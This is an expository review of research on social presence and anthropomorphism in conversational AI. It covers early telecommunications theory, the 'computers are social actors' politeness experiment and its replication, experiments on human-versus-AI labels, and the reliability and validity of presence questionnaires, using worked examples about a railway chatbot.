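# Social presence and anthropomorphism in conversational AI: how the perceptions are measured, what shapes them and what follows

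## What social presence and anthropomorphism mean

Social presence is a person's sense of being with another social being during an exchange. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Both terms are older than today's chatbots, but researchers in psychology and communication now apply them to conversational agents, which are software that people talk to in ordinary language. A chatbot is a conversational agent that works in text. Researchers study these impressions largely for their possible effects. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) cites studies that link social presence to persuasion, attraction and trust. In *Designing for Being-With*, Fried and Hill (2026) worry that people who turn to a chatbot for support will mistake its fluency for empathy or competence.

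### One reply, written two ways

Suppose a passenger asks a railway's chatbot about the 9:40 train. The chatbot could reply, "The 9:40 isn't running. The next train leaves at 10:10." Or it could reply, "Oh no, I'm sorry, your 9:40 isn't running today! I've found you another one at 10:10 :)"

Both versions use the same timetable lookup and give the passenger the same two facts, so the system's abilities are the same and only the wording differs. The chattier version adds an exclamation, an apology, the words "I" and "your", and an emoticon. Each of these is a social cue, a single feature that can prompt a social response. Having the software write this way is human-like design, which is a property of the agent. The passenger may then feel in company or think the software is sorry. These are perceptions, which belong to the passenger. Responses to the same message can also vary, so one traveller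 may warm to the apology while another finds it irritating and a third notices only the time.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction. They use "anthropomimesis" for the deliberate addition of human-like cues and "anthropomorphism" for how people interpret the result. Other researchers separate the two less carefully. In the findings that Oh and colleagues compiled, "anthropomorphism" often refers to how human an avatar (the figure that represents someone on a screen) looks, which is a matter of design.

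An agent's human-likeness is worth distinguishing from social presence because a designer can make an agent more human-like in some respect without changing the user's sense of social presence. In one experiment, social presence rose as the figure on the screen became more human. But in a 2003 experiment by Nowak and Biocca, a less human-like image produced more social presence than either a highly human-like image or no image. Three experiments found that the figure's photographic realism had no effect on social presence, while five of the seven that varied mutual gaze found that it raised social presence.

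### A quality of the medium

The idea of social presence began in the study of telephones and video links, and John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie set it out in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976). *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) recounts that this early work compared speakerphones, other audio systems, video and face-to-face meetings. Short and colleagues defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", together with the salience of the resulting relationship. Salience means how strongly something stands out in a person's attention.

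They gave social presence two components. Intimacy is the feeling of connection between the speakers, which people regulate through eye contact, smiling and distance. Immediacy is the psychological distance between them, which shows in posture and in speech, for instance in the choice of pronouns. They argued that a medium that carried more of these signals would have more social presence, which they called a "quality of the medium itself". *Social Presence Theory* (alexcornell, 2019) reproduces a passage from the book on a limit that better engineering could not remove, the "coffee and biscuits problem". However good the link, nobody can use it "to offer the other chap a cup of tea or a biscuit".

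Short and colleagues treated social presence as a property of the medium, but according to *Cue the Future* (Xu and Liao, 2018), they measured it as the medium's "subjective" quality, through its users' judgements.

Social presence theory predicted that typed messages would feel cold because they carry no voice, face or gesture. Researchers applied the theory to computer messaging from 1978 onwards, and many experiments seemed to support it. The communication researcher Joseph Walther objected that the experiments were too short. Typing is slower than talking, so strangers given the same few minutes in each medium exchanged far less when they typed. Walther argued that, given time, people put into words what they would otherwise show with their faces.

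Walther and Burgoon (1992), in *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated Interaction*, tested this objection by putting 96 people into groups of three strangers. Half the participants met face to face, and the other half used a computer conference where they could post at any time. Every group worked through three tasks over several weeks, and members rated how relaxed, formal, dominant and trusting their partners seemed, among other qualities. Over time, members of the text groups came to rate one another as more relaxed, more trusting and less dominant. On most ratings, time made more difference than the medium. The medium had a significant effect on only one, the balance between social talk and the task, where the text groups were more sociable.

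This is decent evidence against the view that text is cold by nature, but it only partly supports Walther's own account. Walther and Burgoon expected the text groups to start behind and catch up, but those groups were not significantly behind on any rating at the start. Perhaps text is little handicap even at first, or perhaps people who know they will work together for weeks are friendly from the first message; Walther and Burgoon allow for both. With only 32 groups, a modest initial gap could also have gone undetected.

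### An experience of the user

Social presence is hard to describe as a fixed quality of a medium if the same medium can feel cold one week and friendly the next. Virtual reality researchers adopted the idea and redefined it as something the user experiences. The International Society for Presence Research's *The Concept of Presence* (2000) describes presence as a property of an individual that varies between people and over time, though some technologies tend to evoke more of it than others. Social presence became the "sense of being with another", wording that Oh and colleagues take from *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence* (Biocca, Harms and Burgoon, 2003).

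Walther (2012) complains in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* that researchers often use "presence", "copresence" and "social presence" interchangeably, or measure all three and get the same answer. Oh and colleagues separate social presence, the sense of being with another, from telepresence, the feeling of being in some other place, and from self-presence, the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. For a chatbot, only social presence matters much, because a text window gives the user no virtual place or body.

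Treating social presence as the user's perception also allowed the concept to apply to machines. Biocca's *The Cyborg's Dilemma*, published six years before the 2003 definition, distinguished a designer's two possible tasks, conveying a distant person's voice, face or movements so well that the person seems near, and creating an artificial other where no person exists. Biocca's definition covers both. Social presence begins when "a form, behavior, or sensory experience indicates the presence of another intelligence", which may be a human being, an animal, an artificial intelligence or a god. The perceiver builds a model of the other's inner life from whatever cues are available, even when the other is a cartoon.

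Communication researchers describe the same shift in their own terms. Xu and Liao quote the philosopher Gunkel on computers changing from intermediaries into interlocutors. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, write about AI designed to communicate, not merely to mediate communication.

The change altered what a measure of social presence measures. For a telephone call, it measures how well the line conveys a real person, so high social presence is a sign of a good line. The caller's impression of that person can be right or wrong, since a friend who sounded cheerful may not have been. For a chatbot, it measures whether anyone seems to be there, and high social presence is a sign only that the software's output has produced that impression. Whether this is a good thing depends on what the user does next.

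A text chatbot also lacks the cues Short and colleagues had in mind, which were tone of voice, touch, proximity and eye contact. Its remaining cues are wording, timing and whatever it repeats from earlier conversations. For this reason, Fried and Hill treat pacing, pauses and turn length as materials that a designer can adjust.

Users can have these perceptions without being fooled. According to the International Society for Presence Research, people who experience presence can nearly always say correctly that they are using a technology, but at some level they perceive the exchange as if the technology were not there. The society gives "It seemed like a person!" as a typical comment about a computer, and someone can say that without believing that the computer was a person.

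### Anthropomorphism and mind perception

Social presence concerns the encounter, whereas anthropomorphism concerns what the user takes the other party to be. Freire and colleagues describe anthropomorphism as an act of interpretation in which someone treats a system as if it had human-like understanding, concern or personhood, whether or not it does. The term therefore does not imply that the user is mistaken.

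Research on mind perception, which studies how people judge what mental capacities something has, offers the most useful way to divide up such attributions. These judgements fall along two dimensions: agency, which covers planning, self-control, communication and moral action, and experience, which covers pain, pleasure, hunger and consciousness. A newborn baby has plenty of experience in this sense but very little agency. Passengers grant the railway's chatbot agency when they think it weighed up the trains and chose the 10:10, and experience when they think it regrets the trouble. Freire and colleagues stress that granting a system agency does not mean granting it experience. People can credit a system with competence and still deny that it feels anything or that anyone owes it moral concern.

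The way people talk doesn't reliably show which of these they believe. Someone who says "The chatbot thinks the 10:10 is on time" may believe the chatbot has a mind, or may be using shorthand, as in "the car doesn't want to start". Freire and colleagues point out that even the verb in "ChatGPT says" treats ChatGPT as an agent. Researchers who want to know what users attribute to the software have to ask them more directly.

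### When the two perceptions part

Social presence and anthropomorphism are different perceptions, although the cues that make an agent seem present often make it seem human as well. For example, a widower who chats with an agent most evenings might report social presence because his flat feels less empty during the conversation. He might still deny that the agent has any experience, saying that it is a program and doesn't care about him or enjoy the talk. An engineer who gives an agent a day's work might attribute a good deal of agency to it, describing it as clever and saying that it planned the job sensibly and changed its approach when a test failed. Yet she might report no social presence, saying she was alone that afternoon.

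Fried and Hill base a design proposal on the widower's case. They argue that an agent can accompany someone attentively without claiming empathy or equality with a human, and they recommend that designers avoid lines such as "I understand you" when a user is under emotional pressure. They argue from design practice and ran no experiment in which presence rose while anthropomorphism stayed the same. Research on what Freire and colleagues call sociomorphing, the perception of real but nonhuman social capacities, offers some support. Its proponents hold that people respond socially to things they do not anthropomorphize.

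The definitions of social presence, however, imply that anyone who feels it has already attributed some sort of mind to the other. Biocca measures the amount of social presence by how far the user feels access to another's "intelligence, intentions, and sensory impressions", and Oh and colleagues require an entity that appears to be sentient. *Social Presence*, Hartmann's (2023) lecture slides for students, sorts the possibilities by body and mind. A "mindless social agent" can still be present if it has a body, but nothing is present without either a body or a mind. A text chatbot has no body, so on this scheme a user who feels accompanied by one must sense a mind of some kind.

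This narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. The widower probably does sense something that attends to his words and answers them, so he attributes a modest amount of agency to it, but not experience. People can plausibly feel social presence with a text-only agent without attributing feelings to it, but it is much harder to imagine them doing so without attributing any mind to it at all. The engineer's case is easier, because seeing agency in something doesn't imply feeling that you are in its company.

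### How researchers turn impressions into numbers

Nobody can observe a feeling of company directly, so psychologists infer it from the answers to several questions, which should rise and fall together. They call a quality of this kind a construct. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale. After the chat, the user reads a statement such as "I felt that someone was there with me" and marks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researcher averages the answers to several such statements. One weakness of this method is that a questionnaire given after the chat records only a memory of presence, which may have come and gone. According to the International Society for Presence Research, presence occurs instant by instant during an encounter, and an interruption can break it.

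If the railway let passengers pick the chatty or the plain version, and users of the chatty one reported a stronger sense of company, the reason might be that sociable passengers had picked it. Random assignment removes this explanation because, apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in the reply they see. Researchers could still attribute the result only to the rewording as a whole, since the two replies differ in an apology, an emoticon and several pronouns at once. To learn what "I" does, they would have to change only that word.

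To express how large a difference is, researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose the passengers who saw the chatty reply averaged 4.6 for social presence, those who saw the plain one averaged 4.1, and the standard deviation in each group was 1.25. Then d is the difference of 0.5 divided by 1.25, or 0.4. Most researchers follow a rough convention in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random passenger from the chatty group has about a 61% chance of scoring higher than a random passenger from the plain group.

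Because the division removes the units, d can be used to compare experiments that used different scales. But it doesn't show where on the scale people's answers fell. Averages of 2.3 and 1.8 with the same spread would also give a d of 0.4, even though most passengers in both groups would have disagreed that anyone was there.

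## Why people respond to a chatbot as to a person

People treated conversational agents as social partners long before the software could converse well. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version played a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and answered from a set of templates. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, it might ask to hear more about the family. Users still credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues use the term "ELIZA effect" for reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

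The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that ELIZA soon gives users reason to stop perceiving it as a speaker, whereas a conversation with a large language model (the kind of system behind most current chatbots) does not. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing conversation doesn't make the user's impression correct, and may only strengthen the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA showed that people respond to a chatbot as to a person, but not why. One explanation is that the brain responds to social cues automatically, whatever the person believes about their source. Another is that people attribute human qualities to things when they have a motive to, such as loneliness. A third is that people recognise a chatbot as a nonhuman kind of social partner and treat it accordingly. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will respond this way, whether the response will wear off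 and how much it matters that users know they are talking to software.

### Politeness to a computer

The argument that people automatically respond to a computer as they would to a person rests largely on work from the 1990s by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues, known as "computers are social actors". They took findings about how people treat one another and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people.

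People give kinder opinions of someone when that person is the one asking. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask about the author's own book and hears that it was fine, when a stranger might hear something less positive. In 1994 Nass's group tested whether people would also be kinder to a computer that asked about itself. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. Thirty Stanford students each worked with a computer tutor, which showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then set them a 12-question test. The questions had no objectively correct answers, and the computer told every student that they had got the same eight right. It also praised its own teaching as it marked the test. The students then rated the session on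 adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent". Ten did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper.

Students who rated the tutoring computer on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on the study's index, while those who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. The difference is a Cohen's d of about 1.6, twice the size conventionally called large. Ratings given on the tutoring computer also varied less, which Nass's group took as a sign of white lies. The students showed this politeness to a computer that had no voice or face and referred to itself as "this computer", never "I".

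Reeves and Nass concluded that the response is automatic. Throughout human evolution, only living creatures, mostly people, behaved in socially rich ways, so a brain that reacted to praise without checking whether its source was alive would seldom have been wrong. They thought that everyone responds this way, whatever their age or experience. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they understood as a conscious belief that a machine has human qualities. On this view, a passenger can thank a railway's chatbot without believing that it has human qualities. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that people in these experiments behaved socially towards computers even while denying that computers warranted it.

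Nass's group reported similar results for other social rules. For instance, people favoured a computer on their own team. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) concluded from an experiment with 48 people that users respond to a computer's "personality" as they would to a similar human one. But the politeness experiment had no group that rated a human tutor, so it could show that people soften their ratings for a computer but not whether they do so as much as for a person.

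### The same experiment thirty years later

Heyselaar was the first to repeat the politeness experiment directly, in the Netherlands in 2022, using the original scripts and 132 participants. The effect did not replicate. Both groups rated the computer 5.7 on average (d = −0.03), and their ratings varied by about the same amount. With a sample of this size, the result is compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.3 in the original direction, but not with one close to 1.6.

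Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught, marked and praised was new to them. Other research suggests that enthusiasm for a new technology fades. In one study, people who chatted with a chatbot over three weeks rated its likability and their intimacy with it lower with each conversation. If novelty is the explanation, the social response to chatbots should also weaken as people get used to them.

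The novelty account is plausible, but none of these experiments measured novelty. Heyselaar treats voice navigation in 2005 as novel because an experiment found a social response to it, and a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer novel because an experiment didn't. Almost any pattern of results could be explained this way. Another possible explanation is that an experiment with ten students in each group produced a greatly exaggerated result in the first place. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share their data, in which case participants may have been polite on both machines.

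The failed replication is good evidence against the claim that everyone responds this way to any computer. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which supply many of the cues that the 1994 computer deliberately lacked. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the null result for desktop computers but still expects people to apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are new and their social cues are richer. Nass's participants also had only one session with a machine that followed fixed rules. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that current chatbots adapt to the user over repeated conversations, and the original experiments couldn't capture the effects of that adaptation.

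### Three causes of anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism varies a great deal from person to person, more than we would expect of a fully automatic response. The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory in 2007 to explain this variation. Their theory covers the human qualities people attribute to a thing, but not how politely they treat it.

People know more about being human than about being anything else. This knowledge comes to mind first when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar, and they use it unless they have better knowledge.

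The second factor is the wish to understand and predict. *Making meaning by seeing human* traces this to the psychologist White, who in 1959 named the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings "effectance motivation". Attributing human states to an object can give a person at least a rough idea of what it will do next, as when someone decides that the office printer is "in a mood".

Another reason is the wish for company. People who lack it look harder for sources of social connection and, according to *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, may invent them where none exist.

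| Factor | Who should anthropomorphise more | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge about people comes to mind easily | People who know little about how the thing works | It has human features, such as eyes, a voice or fluent speech |
| Wish to understand and predict | People with a strong need for control | It behaves unpredictably, or a lot depends on predicting it |
| Wish for company | Lonely people | Other people are not available |

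Most of the evidence for the first factor concerns human features. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research, reports that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human. Expertise should have the opposite effect. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes an observer who knows about robots and infers that a robot's "eyes" play no part in its vision and are there to put people at ease. As predicted, a recent study by Mara and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised a language model less. This is a correlation, though, and people who are disinclined to see minds in machines may be more likely to read up on how machines work.

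Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested the second factor and found that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. Chicago Booth reports that in one of Epley's tests, thinking about objects activated the brain regions that people use to work out what others are thinking. Epley takes this as a sign that seeing a mind in a thing may be more than a figure of speech. The overlap is suggestive, but a brain region can serve several kinds of reasoning, so its activity doesn't show what someone believes about an object.

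For the third factor, Epley and his colleagues studied how people describe pets and found that lonelier people were more inclined to use human terms. On this theory, a lonely widower who chats with an agent most evenings would be more inclined to see a mind in it than a commuter who wants a train time.

Much of this research concerns animals, gadgets and robots, and it is hard to carry over to chatbots because researchers can't easily assign people at random to be lonely or well informed. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, avoided this problem by having language models play the users in 23,400 conversations with chatbots. They gave each simulated user a short character description and measured the share of its messages that treated the chatbot as having a mind, for instance by asking "What do you think?" Describing the user as having an unmet need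 for company raised this share by 10.2 percentage points, and describing the user as wanting to understand things raised it by 7.6. Both results agree with the theory, but others fit it less well. Describing the user as experienced with AI raised the share by about as much as describing the user as a novice, and extraversion, for which the researchers had no prediction, raised it by 12.1 points.

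This is weak evidence about people, because the instructions described someone who wanted to be listened to and the model then wrote like such a person, which it could have learned to do from novels. Yan and colleagues offer the results only as hypotheses to test with human users.

The theory implies that as chatbots become more fluent, their language should bring users' knowledge about people to mind more readily, but that users should have less need to explain chatbots in human terms as they become more dependable. It doesn't specify which effect will be stronger.

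### Responding socially without seeing a human

Nass's account and the three-factor theory both assume that users draw on their ways of dealing with people. Sociomorphing does not require this assumption. People greet a dog, scold it and read its mood without thinking it is human. The passenger who types "thanks" may likewise be responding to what the chatbot really does, which is to take turns and answer questions.

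Nass would agree that the passenger needn't think they are dealing with a human. But he sees the response as an error, in which a machine's cues trigger an ancient mechanism for responding to people. Supporters of sociomorphing think the passenger may have correctly perceived a different kind of social partner.

The two views are hard to tell apart with a questionnaire, because both allow someone to be polite to a chatbot and deny that it is human. A more informative test is whether people treat chatbots as they treat other people or in a way specific to chatbots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revision of Nass's theory that moves towards the second answer, in which users with enough practice may develop habits for dealing with machines and stop borrowing the ones they use with people. The 1994 politeness result, if it was real,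 is harder to explain by sociomorphing, because the tutoring computer had hardly any social capacities to perceive.

### What changes when people know it is a machine

A chatbot differs from a person both in what it writes and in what the user knows about it. Experimenters can separate the effects of these two differences by showing everyone the same words and changing only the label, "human" or "AI".

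Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003) reports an experiment with 130 students. Each student imagined a plane crash in the desert, ranked 12 salvaged items by their value for survival and discussed the ranking by text with a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program and half believed it was a student in the next room, but all the replies came from the same script. Both groups rated the partner as equally expert, but those who thought it was human wrote longer comments. They also made an average of 11.9 remarks that were either hostile or about the relationship (such as compliments, requests for the partner's view and personal disclosures), compared with 2.8 among those who thought it was a program.

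Students showed some social behaviour towards the "program", but less than a quarter as much as towards a "person". Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found a similar difference in interviews, where participants did more to engage, appease or defer to an interviewer they believed was human. These results count against the idea that people treat machines just as they treat each other, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that people respond socially to something they know is a machine.

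A newer experiment, with replies from a language model, also found that believing the partner was an AI reduced feelings of closeness but did not eliminate them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The students rated closeness by choosing among nine pictures of two circles that overlapped more and more. Afterwards, closeness averaged 4.17 among those who believed the partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI, a d of about 0.25. Even in the second group, closeness had risen by about one step during the exchange.

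Some of that rise may have come from participants warming to a character, as readers of a novel do, rather than feeling close to software. The model wrote its answers as a 25-year-old student with a name and a home town. Participants also wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was an AI, and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label reduces closeness partly by making people put in less effort.

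### Why the label matters in some experiments and not in others

In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Szczuka, Dubé and colleagues (2026) asked 307 people in a mock matchmaking exercise to read ten answers from a possible partner's dating profile. The partner was labelled as either a human or an AI, but a language model had written all the answers. The label made no significant difference to participants' intimate interest or how close they felt to the partner. Their reactions depended instead on how good and how human-like they found the answers.

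Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the opposite in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply, but participants who thought a person had written theirs rated it as more empathic (d = 0.34). Across the nine studies, participants who suspected that the "human" had used AI also found the reply less empathic. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a different language model and 272 participants and found a somewhat larger gap (d = 0.47).

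The likeliest reason for the difference is that Rubin and colleagues' participants had told someone about their own lives and were waiting for an answer. If a person writes "that must have hurt", they have spent a minute on the reader's trouble and perhaps felt something about it. Readers can't infer this from the same sentence if a program wrote it. A dating profile isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so readers have no personal attention to doubt when they see the label. Rubin and colleagues also found that the gap came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as this explanation would predict.

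The experiments also measured different things. Calling a reply empathic usually implies that someone felt something, but a reader can be interested in a profile without deciding whether its writer has feelings. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness, as the matchmaking experiment did, and found an effect. Their participants, however, had spent 15 minutes disclosing things about themselves.

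Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured empathy but used texts addressed to someone else. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. The advice was written by humans or by a language model, and its source label was assigned regardless of which had written it. The label had no significant effect on any of the four ratings, three of which concerned empathy. This suggests that being the person addressed matters more than which feeling the researchers ask about.

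The studies may disagree partly because some were too small to detect a small effect reliably. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, the averages for all four ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label, for both human-written and machine-written texts. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 on a five-point scale, which looks more like a small effect than no effect. The matchmaking experiment could also have missed a small effect. If its 307 participants were split evenly between the labels, it had about an 84% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Rubin and colleagues' first study, but only about a 59% chance of detecting one the size of Kleinert and colleagues'.

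A good enough reply can offset the effect of being labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. But the AI's replies were better than the humans' replies, and when every reply was labeled correctly, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans. In another experiment the paper describes, people who disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a person or a program. Even so, people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over an AI when Rubin and colleagues gave them the choice.

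## Questionnaires that measure social presence

The labelling experiments disagreed partly because some researchers asked about empathy and others about closeness. Such differences are harder to spot in research on social presence, because researchers use that name for all the things they measure. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, report that 81 studies of virtual agents from 2013 to 2018 used 89 questionnaires, and that 76% of these appeared in only one paper. Those questionnaires covered many qualities besides social presence, but researchers also have several to choose from for social presence itself, and the same agent can score high on one and low on another.

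Suppose a railway's chatbot is cold but attentive. When a passenger's 9:40 train isn't running, it answers her in the plain style, with no apology or emoticon, but it keeps track of everything she types. She mentions a bicycle and a connection at noon, and two messages later the chatbot proposes a train that takes bicycles and arrives in time.

### Word pairs and five statements about warmth

Short and colleagues, who introduced the concept, measured it with a semantic differential, a format in which people mark a point between two opposite adjectives. People rated a medium from impersonal to personal, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and unsociable to sociable. The ratings take a few seconds and suit almost any medium, and many later researchers adopted the four pairs. Others objected that such general judgements couldn't capture something as complicated as the sense of being with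 someone. The pairs are also less precise for a chatbot, because "cold" then describes both the medium and the conversation partner.

David Gefen and Detmar Straub also emphasized warmth in the five statements they wrote for a 1997 study of e-mail. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) applied the statements to a chatbot that recommends mobile phone plans. Their experiment examined reply delays and had 202 participants. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the passenger's invented answers beside two columns of statistics from the phone-plan study.

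| "I felt a sense of … in the chatbot" | Passenger's answer | Loading | Loading squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| human contact | 2 | 0.837 | 0.701 |
| personalness | 4 | 0.747 | 0.558 |
| sociability | 2 | 0.855 | 0.731 |
| human warmth | 1 | 0.880 | 0.774 |
| human sensitivity | 2 | 0.856 | 0.733 |
| Total | 11 | 4.175 | 3.497 |

Her score is 11 / 5 = 2.2, well below the midpoint of 4. She gave "personalness" her highest rating because the chatbot had taken her bicycle into account.

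### From loadings to reliability

The loadings come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a common influence behind people's answers. If people who agree with one of the five statements also tend to agree with the other four, a single hidden quantity, called a factor, can account for much of the variation in their answers. When there is only one factor, a statement's loading is the correlation between the answers to that statement and the factor. A loading of 0 means the two are unrelated, and a loading of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

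Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in an item's answers that the factor accounts for. This is 0.880², or about 77%, for "human warmth" but only 56% for "personalness". The other 44% comes from whatever affects that answer alone, such as carelessness or different readings of an unusual word. The passenger's bicycle had this kind of effect when it raised one answer and left the others low.

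Average variance extracted is the mean of the squared loadings:

average variance extracted = 3.497 / 5 ≈ 0.70

So the factor accounts for about 70% of the variation in the answers to a typical item. The total of the five answers is more dependable than any one of them, because the factor pushes all five in the same direction while the influences on single items partly cancel out. Composite reliability estimates how much of the variation in the total comes from the factor. The part due to the factor is the square of the summed loadings. The rest is whatever the factor leaves unexplained in each item, which adds up to 5 − 3.497 = 1.503:

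composite reliability = 4.175² / (4.175² + 1.503) = 17.43 / 18.93 ≈ 0.92

Researchers usually want at least 0.5 for the first figure and 0.7 for the second, and the five statements easily meet both thresholds. The reliability also indicates how precise one person's score is. If passengers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, as in the earlier invented example, the typical error in a single score is 1.25 × √(1 − 0.92), or about 0.35. The passenger's 2.2 is therefore clearly different from a 4, but someone who scored 2.5 could easily have had the same impression as the passenger.

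### Why consistent answers don't prove that a scale measures presence

Both figures depend only on how the answers correlate, so they would be just as high if the common factor were something other than social presence. For example, the factor could be satisfaction, if people who got a good phone plan were pleased with the chatbot and rated all five statements high, while people who got a bad one rated them all low.

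A very high figure can even be a bad sign. Researchers could push the loadings towards 1 by asking about human warmth five times in slightly different words, but they would learn less about the rest of the experience. Three of Gefen and Straub's statements contain the word "human", which may be one reason the answers agree so well. The word also brings the scale close to a measure of anthropomorphism. *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots* combines social presence and anthropomorphism, along with authenticity, in one "human-likeness" factor.

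To show that a scale measures presence, researchers need evidence from outside the scale. Scores should rise when people have more reason to feel that someone is with them, and they should differ from scores for other qualities, such as liking. A common check for this difference, called discriminant validity, is whether a scale's average variance extracted is larger than its squared correlation with another scale. This check isn't very demanding. If the average variance extracted is 0.70, the five statements could correlate at 0.83 with a measure of liking and still pass, because 0.83² is 0.69.

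### Networked Minds

The Networked Minds questionnaire, which focuses much less on warmth, divides social presence into six parts and measures each with six statements scored from 1 to 7 (Harms and Biocca, 2004, *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*).

| Subscale | Sample statement |
| --- | --- |
| Co-presence | "I noticed (my partner)." |
| Attention | "(My partner) remained focused on me throughout our interaction." |
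| Understanding of messages | "It was easy to understand (my partner)." |
| Understanding of emotions | "I could tell how (my partner) felt." |
| Emotional interdependence | "I was sometimes influenced by (my partner's) moods." |
| Behavioural interdependence | "I reciprocated (my partner's) actions." |

Most statements are paired with one that reverses the roles, such as "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner) noticed me". A respondent who pays close attention to an indifferent partner therefore gets a moderate score.

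The cold chatbot scores high on the attention subscale. The passenger gives a 7 to the statement that it stayed focused on her. She gives a 1 to the statements that it was easily distracted and that she lacked its full attention, and these count as 7s because they describe inattention. She was watching the departure board, so her three answers about her own attention count as 5 each. Her average is (7 + 7 + 7 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 6.0, compared with 2.2 for the same conversation on the five statements about warmth.

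Harms and Biocca began with 88 statements for their questionnaire. Five specialists helped cut these to 69, and a trial with 76 people helped reduce them to 50. They then wrote each statement from both sides of the conversation, which gave 100. To test these, they randomly assigned 240 students to a five-minute "get-to-know" conversation face to face, by text message or by video link. The partner was always a person, supposedly another student but actually working with the researchers, so the test did not include conversations with machines. Harms and Biocca then dropped the 64 statements that worked worst and kept 36.

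Each subscale's reliability, measured with a related statistic called Cronbach's alpha, was between 0.81 and 0.87. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same 240 students whose answers were used to choose which statements to keep.

Harms and Biocca also tested whether the scores varied with the situation. Students who had met face to face scored higher than the others on four of the six subscales. On co-presence, for example, they averaged 5.11 against 4.51. The four differences correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.5 to 0.8. The groups did not differ significantly on emotional interdependence or understanding of messages.

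The comparison between text and video did not show the higher presence on video that social presence theory predicts. Four subscales showed no significant difference. The text group scored higher on the other two, averaging 4.46 against 4.08 for understanding messages and 4.82 against 4.42 for understanding emotions. Familiarity may explain part of this, because more than 95% of the students had used the text messenger before, while most were new to the video program.

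Harms and Biocca acknowledge that the questionnaire may be too insensitive or that the theory may be wrong. Walther and Burgoon's experiment gives some reason to doubt the theory, since their text groups didn't do significantly worse on any rating, even at the start. But if the theory is in doubt, the questionnaire has no clear test, because comparing media can validate a measure of presence only if researchers already know which medium produces more of it.

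### When the partner is a machine

Some Networked Minds statements change meaning when the partner is software. A person can get distracted during a conversation, so staying focused reflects something about them, but a chatbot that answers one user's messages has no obvious way to be distracted. The passenger's 6.0 for attention is higher than the 4.93 that the students averaged after talking to someone face to face, but this doesn't mean the chatbot made her feel more accompanied.

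The statements about emotions are harder still. Networked Minds includes "(My partner's) emotions were not clear to me", and agreeing with it lowers the score. Suppose the passenger is sure the chatbot has no emotions. She might agree, since she couldn't make any out, or disagree, since it was clear there were none. These answers put her at opposite ends of the scale, although her belief about the chatbot is the same.

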